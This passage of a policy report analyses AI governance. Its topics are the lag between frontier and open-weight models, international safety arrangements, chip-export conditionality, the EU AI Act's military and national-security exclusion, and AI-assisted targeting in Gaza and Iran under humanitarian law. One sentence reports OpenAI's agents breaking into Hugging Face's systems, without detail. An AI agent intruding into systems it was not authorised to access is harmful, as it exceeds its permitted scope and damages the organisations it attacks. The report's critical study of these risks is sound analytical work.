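The leader pulls ahead at first, but then nears the floor and has little left to gain, while shared progress keeps helping the small developer. With an older estimate of the exponent, its lead peaks after about ten years instead of three.

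The argument depends on better methods spreading to everyone, but companies now keep many of theirs secret. It also depends on loss tracking the abilities people care about and, above all, on both developers learning from the same fixed body of human text. Gundlach and colleagues say they are uncertain about models that learn through reinforcement learning or from data they generate themselves, and leading developers now rely heavily on both. They also concede that a very small difference in loss could decide a contest, such as one between attackers and defenders.

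The evidence so far is mixed. Gundlach and colleagues found that models that are cheap to run were rapidly converging with the best ones, but their comparison of models by size was inconclusive. Epoch estimated that open-weight models lagged by an average of about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026, so the general gap did not shrink, although the gap AISI found in hacking did.

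Small developers can still pose a safety risk, though, without catching up to the leader. If a certain level of skill is enough to help someone make a pathogen, the danger begins when a freely available model reaches that level, and a developer that stays four months behind the leader gets there four months later. The geographic objection depends only on the weaker claim that small developers follow at a steady lag, which the record of the past two years supports well.

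### The time the frontier buys

Supporters of frontier rules can cite the lag between closed and open-weight models as an argument for their approach. If the leading closed models acquire a dangerous ability first, testers can find it and warn everyone else while the developer still controls access. Gundlach and colleagues call this period a "governance window", in which regulators can target a few large organisations and those organisations can work out safety procedures before the ability becomes common. AISI similarly describes the lag in hacking ability as time for defenders to prepare.

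This is a good argument for examining frontier models first and sharing the results quickly. In April 2026 AISI recorded jumps in the hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 that were among the largest it had seen. Three months later the best open model was still well short of the leading models, so defenders who acted on the warning had a head start.

But a warning only helps people who can act on it in time. Software companies can fix a flaw within weeks, but hospitals and water utilities may take much longer to install the fix. The Next Web reports Henry Papadatos of SaferAI's view that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. The problem is worse for biological threats, because four months is very little time to develop and distribute a vaccine.

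Open models can also help defenders in that period. In July, Hugging Face used the Chinese model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems. Any proposal to restrict open weights should account for the loss of this defensive use.

The reply also depends on the leading developer letting outsiders test its models and withholding their release if necessary. If a company that publishes its weights took the lead, regulators would discover the danger at about the same time as everyone else. No such company is ahead now, but a three-month gap does little to ensure that this will last.

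### Who has joined international arrangements

An agreement among enough countries would answer the geographic objection, but the newest attempt, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, shows how far off that is. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed it on 9 November 2026. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* reported that Google, Meta, the United States and China did not sign. The United States and China build nearly all of the most capable models.

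Many other countries have hardly taken part in such arrangements at all. In 2024 the UN's AI Advisory Body's *Governing AI for Humanity* examined seven prominent AI initiatives from outside the United Nations and found that seven countries were party to all of them and 118 to none. Most of the 118 are in the global South. The count leaves out UN instruments such as UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics, so it overstates their isolation somewhat, but those instruments are not binding either. (The UN has since set up a scientific panel on AI.)

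Other countries fall between these groups, with large markets or regional influence but no frontier developer of their own. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examines the laws, guidance and strategies of twenty such jurisdictions, counting the EU as one, for provisions on assessing systemic risk, evaluating models, prohibiting dangerous uses and reporting serious incidents. Sixteen had provisions in at least three of these areas. But only 22% of the provisions were in binding law, and no jurisdiction outside the EU legally required developers to evaluate their models.

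Most of the binding duties fell on the companies that use or sell AI products. That is sensible for a country that can fine a local bank but can't license Moonshot or OpenAI, though it leaves the country dependent on someone else to find out whether the underlying model can help with a weapon. Schwab and colleagues discuss Anton Leicht's view that middle powers should accept this and concentrate on how people deploy AI, because outside attempts to constrain frontier developers have a marginal effect at best. They reply that countries can close many of their domestic gaps without waiting for an international agreement. Both could be right, since better incident reporting in Kenya or Brazil would be useful even if it didn't affect how Californian companies train their models.

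### Making access to chips conditional on oversight

Belfield proposes using the supply of chips to get more countries to regulate frontier AI. Each country would regulate its own frontier developers, and an international agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency would certify that each country's rules met a common standard. Under his proposed Secure Chips Agreement, countries without certified rules could not import the most advanced chips. Unlike the American rule of November 2026, the agreement would let a country regain access by overseeing its developers properly.

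Belfield argues that such a system could work because the supply chain is so concentrated. Each item covered by nuclear export controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, whereas many of the steps in making AI chips depend on only one to three companies each. But he assumes that progress will continue to depend mainly on ever larger amounts of compute, and says that major gains in efficiency would make his proposals much less compelling. Such gains have since occurred. If Kimi K2.5 took only 5.8 × 10^24 operations to train, a country might need few new chips to train a dangerous model, and China would have a further incentive to make its own chips.

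Inspectors would also need to find out what people do with the chips. Ansari assessed 20 hardware mechanisms for doing this and found that the ones a treaty needs most are the least developed. Cloud companies can already supply billing and usage records, but a meter built into the chip to count operations would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. Meanwhile, the concentration that makes the scheme possible is declining. Ansari suggests that inspectors should aim for chips that reveal tampering, as nuclear seals do, because tamper-proof chips are unrealistic.

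Testing open models before their weights are released would be a more modest step and could start much sooner. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 as an online service on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. The British and American institutes tested the model in between and published their findings on 23 July. They had no power to delay the release, and four days was hardly enough time for anyone to prepare.

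## The EU AI Act's exclusion of military and national security systems

Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act excludes military, defence and national security systems. The Act applies to a Chinese company that sells a model in France, but not to the French army's targeting software. The amendments of July 2026 did not change the exclusion. Critics have objected to it since 2021, though most of their objections concern police and intelligence services more than the military.

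### What Article 2(3) covers

Article 2 of the EU AI Act exempts an AI system "where and in so far" somebody sells, supplies or uses it "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whatever type of organisation they belong to. The Act therefore exempts a private contractor that flies surveillance drones for an army, but it applies to an army unit that uses the same drones to help find flood victims. A list of exempt bodies would have been easier to apply, but it would have exempted everything those bodies did, including work unrelated to defence.

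The word "exclusively" matters most when a system has more than one purpose. The EU AI Act's *Recital 24*, part of the explanatory text that courts use to interpret the articles, sets out what happens:

| What the provider sells the system for | Who uses it, and for what | Does the Act apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Military purposes only | An army, in operations | No |
| Military purposes only | Police, in a criminal investigation | Yes, and the police must make sure the system complies |
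| Military and civilian purposes | Anyone | Yes for the provider, but an army's own use is exempt |
| Civilian purposes only | An army, in operations | Not to the army's use |

The Act does not define national security. The European Commission's *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* use a definition from the EU's Court of Justice. It covers the prevention of activities, such as terrorism, that could seriously destabilise a country's basic structures or directly threaten its population, but it does not cover road safety or the running of the courts. The guidelines also place Europol and Frontex, the EU's police and border agencies, within the Act. The guidelines are not binding, so the court could interpret the exclusion differently.

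### An army's system in police hands

Suppose a company builds a system that identifies faces in drone footage. It sells the system only to an army, which uses it to recognise enemy fighters near a base abroad. Neither the company nor the army has any duties under the Act.

The army then lends the system to a city's police force for a weekend, to look for known pickpockets at a festival. The loan, however short, brings the system under the Act. The police become responsible for the system's compliance and, according to the Commission's guidelines, must verify that it complies before they use it.

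The Act bans police from using real-time facial recognition in public places, except to find certain victims and missing people, to prevent specific threats such as a terrorist attack, or to find suspects in certain serious crimes. Pickpocketing is not among those crimes, so police cannot legally scan a crowd live to find pickpockets.

Searching recorded footage after the festival would instead be a high-risk use. The duties for high-risk uses start in December 2027, so a loan before then would face few requirements under the Act, although data protection law would apply. After that date, a provider would have to show that the system complies. An organisation that makes a system high-risk by changing its purpose normally becomes its provider, so the provider here would probably be the police. They would have to document training data that they have never seen and that the army may have classified.

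The European Union's amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), requires the original provider to help a new one by handing over technical documentation, explaining known failures and allowing access for testing. But the original provider has no such duty if it clearly specified that nobody should turn its product into a high-risk system, and a military supplier could put that clause in every contract. It is also unclear whether the duty binds a company whose original sale was outside the Act. Without this help, the police might be unable to use the system lawfully, but that protects the public only if a regulator learns of the loan.

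Statewatch's *Automating Authority*, a critical study of AI in European policing, reads the exclusion as exempting police whenever they use AI for national security. The Commission's guidelines place police work within the Act, including the prevention of threats to public security. The Commission's reading is more convincing when applied to ordinary counter-terrorism policing, because the Act's ban on live facial recognition has its own exception for terrorist attacks. Police would not need that exception if all counter-terrorism were already outside the Act.

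Yet an intelligence service, or a private firm it hired, could scan the same crowd for the same bomber without any duties under the Act. The type of organisation is legally irrelevant, but in a case like this it may be the best evidence of the purpose.

### Companies that sell general-purpose models to armies

The military exclusion in Article 2(3) mentions only "AI systems". Two other exclusions in the same article, for scientific research and for development before a product reaches the market, cover "AI systems or AI models". This difference suggests that the military exclusion does not free the maker of a general-purpose model from its duties.

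A company that offers a frontier model to the European public must test the model for systemic risks and protect it from theft, even if the company also sells it to a defence ministry. The ministry has no duties under the Act when it builds a targeting tool on the model.

A model trained for one army and never offered to anyone else is a harder case. The Act's duties begin when a provider places a model on the EU market, which means supplying it in the course of a commercial activity. A paid contract with a ministry looks commercial, but the company could cite the opening of Article 2(3), which protects member states' powers over national security, and argue that the EU has no authority to inspect a model made for national defence. The Court of Justice interprets security exceptions narrowly, which favours applying the duties. Still, the argument for applying them rests mainly on the absence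 of the word "models" from the military exclusion, and a company with a lucrative defence contract would have good reason to challenge it in court.

In effect, the EU AI Act exempts companies that build AI systems only for armies, but if a company sells the same general-purpose model to everyone, the Act exempts only the military's use of it.

### The reasons for the exclusion

The first legal reason Recital 24 gives for the exclusion is the division of powers in the EU. Under Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, national security remains the sole responsibility of each member state. The Act rests mainly on the EU's power to regulate its internal market, which is an awkward basis for regulating military operations.

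The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), a civil liberties group, answered this argument in 2022, while the Act was still a draft. Its briefing *Scope of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act (AIA)* argued that the Act regulates products, not security policy. A rule that software must be accurate and secure does not determine whom a government watches. This is a good reply for products that companies sell across Europe, but a weaker one for a system that an army builds for itself.

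For military and defence systems, the recital adds that public international law is "the more appropriate legal framework", particularly where AI is involved in lethal force. This is the strongest reason for keeping weapons out of the Act. The Act's high-risk list does not include choosing military targets, so most targeting software would still not be high-risk if legislators deleted Article 2(3). To cover it, they would have to add a new category and decide what duties such as human oversight mean in combat, which should be done in a different law.

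The argument from international law has limits. International law mainly binds states and the people who fight for them, so it does little to govern how a software company documents its training data. It also does not obviously apply to an intelligence service that watches people at home in peacetime. For national security, the recital instead cites member states' powers, the operational needs of security work and each country's own rules. Those rules protect people better in some countries than in others.

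One practical reason for the exclusion is secrecy, since documents that describe how a system recognises tanks would also help an enemy hide them. But legislators found a milder solution for the police, who must register their high-risk systems in a part of the EU database that the public can't see, and they could have created something similar for armies. The comparison isn't exact, because a closed register of military systems would be a more attractive target for foreign spies, but secrecy is still a better argument for special procedures than for a full exemption.

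The military's need for speed is harder to accommodate. The European Parliament's June 2026 notice *MEPs back new EU defence innovation programme* calls fast and low-cost innovation cycles critical in light of Russia's war against Ukraine. If a drone unit has to retrain its image-recognition software every few weeks because the enemy has changed its camouflage, requiring a new civilian-style assessment each time could leave soldiers with software that no longer works.

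European armies also rely on allies. The Act normally covers a foreign system if people use its output in the EU. If an American system analyses satellite images in Virginia and sends the results to Polish officers, Article 2(3) exempts it as long as the officers use the results exclusively for defence. Without that provision, the American operator might have to satisfy European regulators or stop sharing the results.

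### Objections about police and intelligence services

The European Commission's 2021 proposal excluded only systems for exclusively military purposes. Later that year, the member states' negotiators added an exclusion for national security. ECNL opposed the addition in a 2022 briefing that EDRi and six other groups supported.

ECNL wanted legislators to limit the military exclusion to operations by military forces under the EU's common foreign and security policy, rather than delete it. For national security, it proposed wording under which existing EU law would continue to apply. The best-known campaign against the clause therefore accepted that a law on AI products should exempt some military operations.

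The groups feared that governments could bring back banned systems by invoking national security. They gave the example of Pegasus, spyware from the Israeli company NSO Group. EDRi's *EU AI Act needs clear safeguards for AI systems* (2022) says Pegasus was developed exclusively for national security, but that governments later used it to spy on ministers, journalists and dissidents. Pegasus breaks into phones and is not obviously AI, but the analogy is fair because the "national security" label did little to control how customers used it.

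A second complaint is that the term "national security" is vague. *The AI Act should not contain exemptions for 'national security'*, an EUobserver opinion piece by an ECNL staff member, says the term is open to abuse because it has no strict, agreed definition. That is slightly overstated, since the Court of Justice had already defined it in 2020, but the definition does not settle much. The legal scholar Plixavra Vogiatzoglou points out in Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* (2024) that EU law defines public security, which the Act does cover, by reference to nearly the same interests and threats. The court distinguishes the two by how serious and specific a threat is, which a developer can't know when it puts a product on sale, perhaps years before anyone uses it.

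Vogiatzoglou also argues that the clause conflicts with earlier case law. In *La Quadrature du Net*, a 2020 case about the retention of phone and internet data, the court held that a government can't escape EU law merely by citing national security. She reads the exception as covering only what the state does without involving private companies, whereas Article 2(3) covers private companies as well. Korff (2022) examined the draft for ECNL in *Opinion on the implications of the exclusion from new binding European instruments*. ECNL concluded from his work that a blanket national security exemption was incompatible with EU law.

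The member states can reasonably answer that the 2020 case concerned privacy legislation that already imposed duties on phone companies, and that governments wanted to set those duties aside. With the AI Act, legislators chose not to create the duties at all, and they don't have to regulate every product. If the court accepts that distinction, it will probably uphold the exclusion. If it doesn't, it could limit the exclusion to systems that governments run without private help, which would bring many suppliers under the Act.

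EU data protection law still provides some protection either way. The general data protection law and the separate law on police data have similar national security exclusions, but the court's case law limits those exclusions. If an intelligence service obtains people's data from an internet company, data protection law still governs at least part of how that data is handled.

Vogiatzoglou doubts that many companies will build products only for national security. A supplier that also wants to sell to police has to make a version that complies with the Act, and a second version for a few intelligence agencies may not be profitable. This is plausible for small suppliers, but less reassuring where an agency has a large budget or can use a frontier model that someone else has already paid to develop.

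### Military systems that enter civilian life

Other objections concern the risks that military technology poses, mostly to civilians. For *Europe's AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life*, Besliu (2026) interviewed researchers and campaigners who worry about systems that armies develop in secret and police or companies later adopt. Frank Slijper of the Dutch peace organisation PAX warned that developers may train such systems on data that would not meet civilian standards, such as classified material or images of people who never consented.

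As the festival example shows, the Act applies once the police borrow the system. Aljosa Ajanovic of EDRi replied that this is too late, because regulators can no longer fully examine how developers collected the data or what they assumed about the people in it. He has a point about the data, which is hard to reconstruct years later. But a regulator can still test a finished system for errors and refuse to allow it if the documents are missing.

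Emanuele Gambula of the legal research group Lexify disputed the idea that military AI is ungoverned. Procurement contracts, certification and operational standards already impose requirements that he called "de facto mandatory". An army has strong reasons to check that software works, since its soldiers depend on it, but much weaker reasons to check for errors that become important only when the police adopt it, such as misidentifying dark-skinned shoppers.

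Besliu names two companies, Indra of Spain and HENSOLDT of Germany, that receive EU defence money and also develop dual-use AI. HENSOLDT confirmed that its mission computers, which can connect military sensors to civilian aircraft, were in operational use, but said nobody had deployed them for civilian purposes. Besliu documents no case in which a military AI system entered civilian use without the assessment the Act requires, so the gap is a plausible but unproven risk. Such cases would be hard to find, however, because no EU institution tracks what happens to AI systems after a defence research project ends.

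Ajanovic also wants prohibitions and safeguards for AI in military settings. This is a direct objection to leaving military AI unregulated, unlike the complaints about police, intelligence agencies and later civilian use. Adding more civilian documentation requirements to the AI Act would not address it.

### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. The convention requires governments to make sure that the use of AI is consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It has different rules for defence and national security, which Article 2(3) of the AI Act groups together.

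Under Article 3(2), a country need not apply the convention to activities that protect its national security interests, but those activities must be consistent with international law, including human rights law, and respect democratic institutions. Article 3(4) excludes national defence from the convention without any such condition.

The difference comes largely from the Council of Europe's history. Its founding statute of 1949 already excluded national defence from its work, so the defence clause is poor evidence of what the negotiators thought about military AI. They had more choice over national security. Vogiatzoglou finds that exemption particularly hard to justify because the European Convention on Human Rights, the Council's central treaty, has no general exclusion for national security.

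If an intelligence service uses facial recognition to identify everyone at a protest, its government can decline to apply the Council of Europe's AI convention. A protester could still complain under the European Convention on Human Rights that the surveillance violated their privacy. The same is true in an EU country when the AI Act does not apply, because all EU members have ratified the human rights convention. The condition in Article 3(2) of the AI convention, that exempt activities comply with international law, therefore adds little to European governments' existing obligations, although it makes it harder for them to claim that the exemption frees them from all rules.

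*When National Security Becomes a Shield for Evading AI Accountability* (Prabu and Wisniak, 2026) criticises the AI Act's exclusion and says that biometric surveillance and algorithmic risk assessment remain largely unregulated in national security work.

### Proposals for separate EU rules

The European Parliament has asked for rules on military AI for years. In January 2021 it adopted a non-binding report that, according to the defence publication Janes, called for an EU strategy to prohibit lethal autonomous weapons. Finabel (2026), a Brussels organisation that promotes cooperation between European armies, still found no binding legislation on the use of AI in conflict, either in the EU or internationally. It called on the EU to regulate military AI in line with the law of armed conflict and to push for regulation abroad.

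Parliament returned to the subject on 12 November 2026, in a resolution mainly about AI in democracy and public administration. The Brussels Times' *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance* (2026) reports that members also called for an international agreement on technologies that affect global security. They passed it by 405 votes to 133, but the resolution does not oblige the Commission or any government to act.

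The EU treaties make a military version of the AI Act difficult. The EU can't adopt ordinary legislation under its common foreign and security policy, where member states usually decide unanimously, so one government could block a strict rule. The EU has more power over the market for military equipment and already has laws on defence procurement. It could perhaps use them to require testing or documentation from suppliers without claiming authority over how armies fight.

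In 2026, however, the EU was mostly trying to speed up defence projects. In September, Parliament approved changes that give authorities 42 working days, with limited extensions, to decide on permits for projects such as arms factories. If they miss the deadline, the project counts as approved, according to The Brussels Times' *EU Parliament supports new defence readiness measures* (2026). These rules concern buildings and purchases more than software, but they suggest a proposal for new checks on military AI would meet resistance.

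The EU does limit which autonomous weapons its own money can fund. The European Defence Fund, which supports joint military research, awarded nearly €1 billion to 62 projects in its 2024 round, including an AI-driven swarm of ten drones. CMS's *AI in Defence in Europe* (2026) explains that the fund will not pay for autonomous weapons that could select and strike individuals without meaningful human control. A company that wants a grant must therefore design its weapon within that limit. The limit does not stop a member state from buying such a weapon with its own money.

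## AI in military targeting in Gaza and Iran, and the law that applies to it

The EU left military AI to international law partly because its legislators thought that law was better suited to governing lethal force. Israel's war in Gaza and the American war with Iran are the best public evidence of how well the law works when militaries use AI to find targets. Both militaries say that a person approves every strike, which would make the software decision support, however little time the person spends on the decision.

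### Three Israeli systems

In April 2024 the magazines +972 and Local Call published accounts by unnamed Israeli intelligence officers of how the army was using AI in Gaza. These accounts and the army's own statements describe three systems:

- Habsora ("the Gospel") suggests buildings and other objects that may have a military use. Israel's armed forces, the IDF (2024), say they first used it in operations in 2021.
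- Lavender deals with people. According to the Lieber Institute's *Israel’s Use of AI-DSS and Facial Recognition Technology*, it reportedly learned from labelled data on Hamas members and then scored other Palestinians from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to an armed group.
- Where's Daddy reportedly tracked people whom Lavender had flagged and told the army when they had gone home. The army then bombed some of them there, along with their families.

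Lavender reportedly marked 37,000 people in the first six weeks of the war, with an error rate of about 10%. Longreads (2024) quotes the original article's claim that officers often spent only "20 seconds" on a target, mainly to make sure it was a man. At that speed, one officer could review all 37,000 names in about 206 hours. If the error rate was 10%, roughly 3,700 people were marked by mistake, though nobody has published how many of them the army attacked.

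The 10% error rate came from a random sample of Lavender's predictions that the intelligence unit checked before the army approved wide use, according to Ynetnews. The unit was therefore measuring errors against the army's own definition of a Hamas operative. The Lieber Institute's article cites sources who said that the army loosened this definition, and that the system then picked out police and civil defence workers, whom the law normally treats as civilians. By the legal standard, the error rate could have been well above 10%.

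The IDF calls the claim that these systems select targets "completely false." It says an analyst must examine the intelligence independently, another officer must approve the target, and a commander then decides whether to strike. It describes Lavender as a database and says nobody may treat a person as a target merely because he is in it. +972 had also reported that the army accepted 15 to 20 civilian deaths for each low-ranking militant, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024). The IDF says its procedures require a separate assessment of civilian harm for every strike.

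The IDF and the officers could both be right about independent checks, because an army can require a check that officers under pressure skip. But their accounts of what Lavender does contradict each other. In 2024 the IDF told the Guardian that it used no AI system that tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist, but the officers said Lavender made such predictions. Outsiders can't examine the software to find out which account is true.

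As the officers described it, Lavender is a narrow system that does one classification task, and none of these accounts involves a frontier language model. A law that covered only frontier systems would not have applied to any of the three systems, even without a military exclusion.

### The Maven Smart System in Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* says Maven, a targeting platform built by the software company Palantir, helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. That was ten times as many as was possible before Maven. Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026) reports a total of more than 13,000 by 8 April.

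An officer who uses Maven works roughly like this:

1. Computer-vision models scan satellite images and drone video and draw a yellow box around each possible target.
2. A person reviews the label.
3. Maven shows the target on a map together with radar, intercepted signals and other intelligence. In 2024 the American command for the Middle East, Central Command, fed it from 179 data sources.
4. The software ranks the available aircraft and weapons by factors such as distance, fuel and time to strike.
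5. The officer orders the strike in the same program and watches the result.

Maven's vision models are narrow, but it also includes a frontier language model, Anthropic's Claude, which analysts can question in ordinary English. CSIS reports that language models can find patterns across thousands of detections and suggest courses of action. An unnamed official told the journalist Katrina Manson that language models made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision.

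Claude's role in choosing targets is unclear. The Washington Post reported, according to The Decoder, that the combined system suggested hundreds of targets, ranked them and gave their coordinates. A source close to Anthropic told Channel 4 News' *Inside Anthropic’s battle with the Pentagon* that Claude did not draw up target lists. Other parts of Maven may have done that. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, said humans would always make the final decision, but DefenseScoop notes that he did not name the systems his command used.

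The only public error rates are for Maven's narrow vision models, which identify objects. According to 2024 Pentagon data cited by Air Force Times, Maven was about 60% accurate at this task, compared with 84% for human analysts, and its accuracy fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. CSIS says Maven has improved dramatically since then but gives no newer rate. A law covering only frontier models, with no military exclusion, could have made Anthropic test Claude before delivery, but it would not have applied to the vision models.

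### The school in Minab

At least two missiles, apparently American, hit a primary school in the Iranian city of Minab on the first morning of the war. Airwars (2026), a group that records civilian casualties, has identified 157 people who died by name, including 123 children. The school had once been part of a military base.

The explanation for the Minab school strike has changed several times. In March, officials told the New York Times that human error rather than new technology was probably the cause, and former military officials said much the same to Albergotti (2026) in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. In July, CNN's sources said that officers, for the sake of "expediency", had ignored repeated warnings to re-check old intelligence. *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (The New Arab, 2026) says those warnings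 were built into the Pentagon's target-development software.

By September, American media were reporting that Pentagon investigators blamed the strike on an Iranian primary school on flawed intelligence, outdated images and too much reliance on AI. A Chinese summary, 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), gives the details. Commercial satellite images from 2018 already showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. An American analyst noticed the change in 2019, but recorded it in a system not connected to the main military database. Some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag out-of-date information. Palantir said it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding gaps in it.

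These accounts conflict less than the headlines suggest. An old database entry listed a military site, the software passed it on, and people working very fast trusted it. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Maven recommended the site. Retired general David Petraeus said he believed a human made the final decision, which is compatible with the Bloomberg report.

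Better image recognition might not have saved the school, because the mistake was in the database. A warning might not have saved it either, if CNN's sources are right that officers ignored the warnings they had. A stricter design would block a strike on any target whose intelligence is several years old until someone has looked at a recent image. This requirement applies to the whole targeting system, and rules on AI models, large or small, would not obviously include it.

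### What the law requires

| Rule | Does it cover decision-support software? | Who can check compliance? |
|---|---|---|
| Distinction, proportionality and precautions | Indirectly, because they govern the attack whatever tools the attacker uses | The attacker's own lawyers and investigators; sometimes UN missions and courts |
| Article 36 weapons review | Disputed | The state that acquires the weapon |
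| US Directive 3000.09 | Generally not | Pentagon officials, with some oversight from Congress |

International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, requires attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants and to aim only at military targets. Its proportionality rule forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the concrete military advantage. Attackers must also take precautions, including doing everything feasible to verify a target.

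Suppose Habsora suggests an apartment building as a target, a commander approves the strike without looking at the evidence, and the building turns out to contain only families. The commander has probably broken the duty to take precautions under international humanitarian law. That law has no standard for how often a recommendation may be wrong, so a developer who trained the software on poor data has probably not broken it.

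The Lieber Institute's article argues that a 20-second check can never satisfy the duty of distinction. It also points out that a system can estimate the probability that a man is a fighter, but proportionality requires a judgement that no statistic can supply. A score of 95 does not help a commander decide how many neighbours' deaths would be excessive, and it may make him less inclined to question the target.

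Outside checks are weak. A UN mission that examined the Minab strike cited grounds to believe it was a war crime, according to EconoTimes, but such a mission can't force the Pentagon to hand over its software logs. The International Criminal Court can try people for crimes in Gaza because Palestine is a member, but Iran, Israel and the United States are not members. Crootof (2026) adds in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* that nobody is criminally liable for an accident unless someone acted wilfully, and that neither international nor American law gives the victims a remedy.

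### Legal review of new weapons

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires a state to determine whether international law would forbid the use of a new weapon, means or method of warfare in some or all circumstances. The article does not mention software. A lawyer could reasonably call Lavender a new method of warfare because it changes how an army chooses whom to kill, but an army could also call it an intelligence tool for organizing information and skip the review.

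Neither Israel nor the United States has joined the protocol, though the Pentagon reviews new weapons under its own policy. States that have joined don't have to publish their reviews, or even say that they carried one out. Reviewing a weapon before approval also works better for a missile, which changes little afterward, than for targeting software, which engineers may retrain every few weeks. The article sets no threshold for how large a change requires another review.

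### Directive 3000.09

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09. It requires realistic testing and requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force. Senior officials must approve many autonomous weapons before development and again before use, but the deputy secretary can waive that approval in cases of urgent military need. Breaking Defense reported that the 2023 revision added a flowchart and a working group but no major new limits.

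The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. A recommendation from Maven therefore falls outside the definition as long as a person has to click before a missile is launched. The same would be true of Lavender, since 20 seconds of human attention is still an intervention. Just Security notes that the military fields some weapons as semi-autonomous even though they can operate fully autonomously, and only doctrine and policy keep them in that category.

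In June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update its 2023 directive within 90 days, so parts of the text may have changed. In a letter that month, Senator Ruben Gallego asked how the new version would prevent friendly fire caused by the "targeting recommendations" of decision-support systems (Gallego, 2026). A Senate committee also approved rules on autonomous weapons and military AI. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the House version left more to the Pentagon.

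### The case for relying on these rules

The law of armed conflict is meant to apply in the same way whatever technology an army uses. Bombing a school because of outdated information may be unlawful, or it may be tragic but lawful, and this doesn't depend on whether the information came from a paper map or a database. Crootof lists American mistakes from before the current AI tools, including strikes in Afghanistan that killed at least 42 people at a medical facility in 2015 and ten civilians in 2021. She argues that the Pentagon's process for choosing targets is at fault and that blaming AI would be a mistake.

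AI could also make the law easier to obey. Experts who studied more than 2,000 incidents found that misidentification caused half of civilian harm incidents in Afghanistan, so a tool that identified targets better would save lives. Armies also want such tools for their own benefit, because a missile that mistakenly hits a school fails to hit the enemy. In an American exercise series, about 20 people using Maven matched a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 people in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. An army could use some of the time it saves to check targets.

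Civilian product law is poorly suited to war. The provider of a hiring program has to reduce the risk to everyone the program assesses, but an army buys targeting software to harm some of the people it identifies. A market regulator would have to decide how many false identifications are acceptable to allow a faster attack on a missile battery. It has neither the expertise nor the democratic mandate to make that decision, and the enemy would not follow its rules.

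This is a convincing reason to keep targeting software out of a law like the EU AI Act, but it doesn't show that the existing rules are enough. Armies certify their aircraft as safe to fly under military standards, and the Geneva Conventions don't make that unnecessary. An army could set error limits for its targeting software in the same way.

Crootof's argument depends on the institution wanting to avoid mistakes. Under President Biden, the Pentagon hired about 166 people to reduce civilian harm and wrote a formal policy. She reports that under Pete Hegseth, the Pentagon has scrapped the policy and eliminated the posts. American law requires the Pentagon to have a policy on civilian casualties and to run a centre for civilian protection, but that evidently did not prevent the cuts.

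### Reliability and secrecy

*Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) argues that modern AI fails in ways that existing military rules don't address. A model that has learned to recognise vehicles in forests may misidentify them in a desert. A model trained on many landscapes but tested only in temperate Europe may do badly in the tropics, and its users may not notice. Performance can also decline after deployment. Current certification procedures were developed for conventional weapons and have few measures for these problems.

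A commander can't fix such problems by being careful. If he doesn't know that the software's accuracy falls below 30% in a dust storm, he may take every precaution that seems reasonable to him and still kill the wrong people. His legal responsibility would depend on what he knew. Somebody has to test the software beforehand, tell him the result and stop him from using it where it doesn't work.

An army may find out little about AI's role in a strike afterwards. An American strike in Iraq killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student, in February 2024. That month, Central Command's chief technology officer said Maven's algorithms had helped identify targets for the strikes. Two years later, a spokesperson first said there was no indication that AI had been used, then that the military had "no way of knowing", according to Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted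 strike?* (2026). Airwars has reviewed hundreds of American assessments of civilian harm and found none that looked into the targeting technology.

An army that doesn't record which strikes used AI can't tell whether AI makes its strikes more or less accurate. Outsiders have even less information. In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) found no evidence that Maven reduced civilian harm in Somalia after its introduction there in December 2017. But he could not show that it increased the harm, because the number of strikes that used Maven is classified, at least for Iraq and Syria, and many other things changed in those wars.

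Self-review is also slow. According to Egypt Independent, members of Congress said that the officer who investigated the Minab strike submitted a first report in April and that Central Command had kept it since. The Pentagon had still not released its findings when O'Connor (2026) wrote about them in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* on 26 November. Some secrecy is reasonable, but it need not prevent a short public statement of what went wrong or a confidential review by somebody outside the chain of command.

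### Escalation

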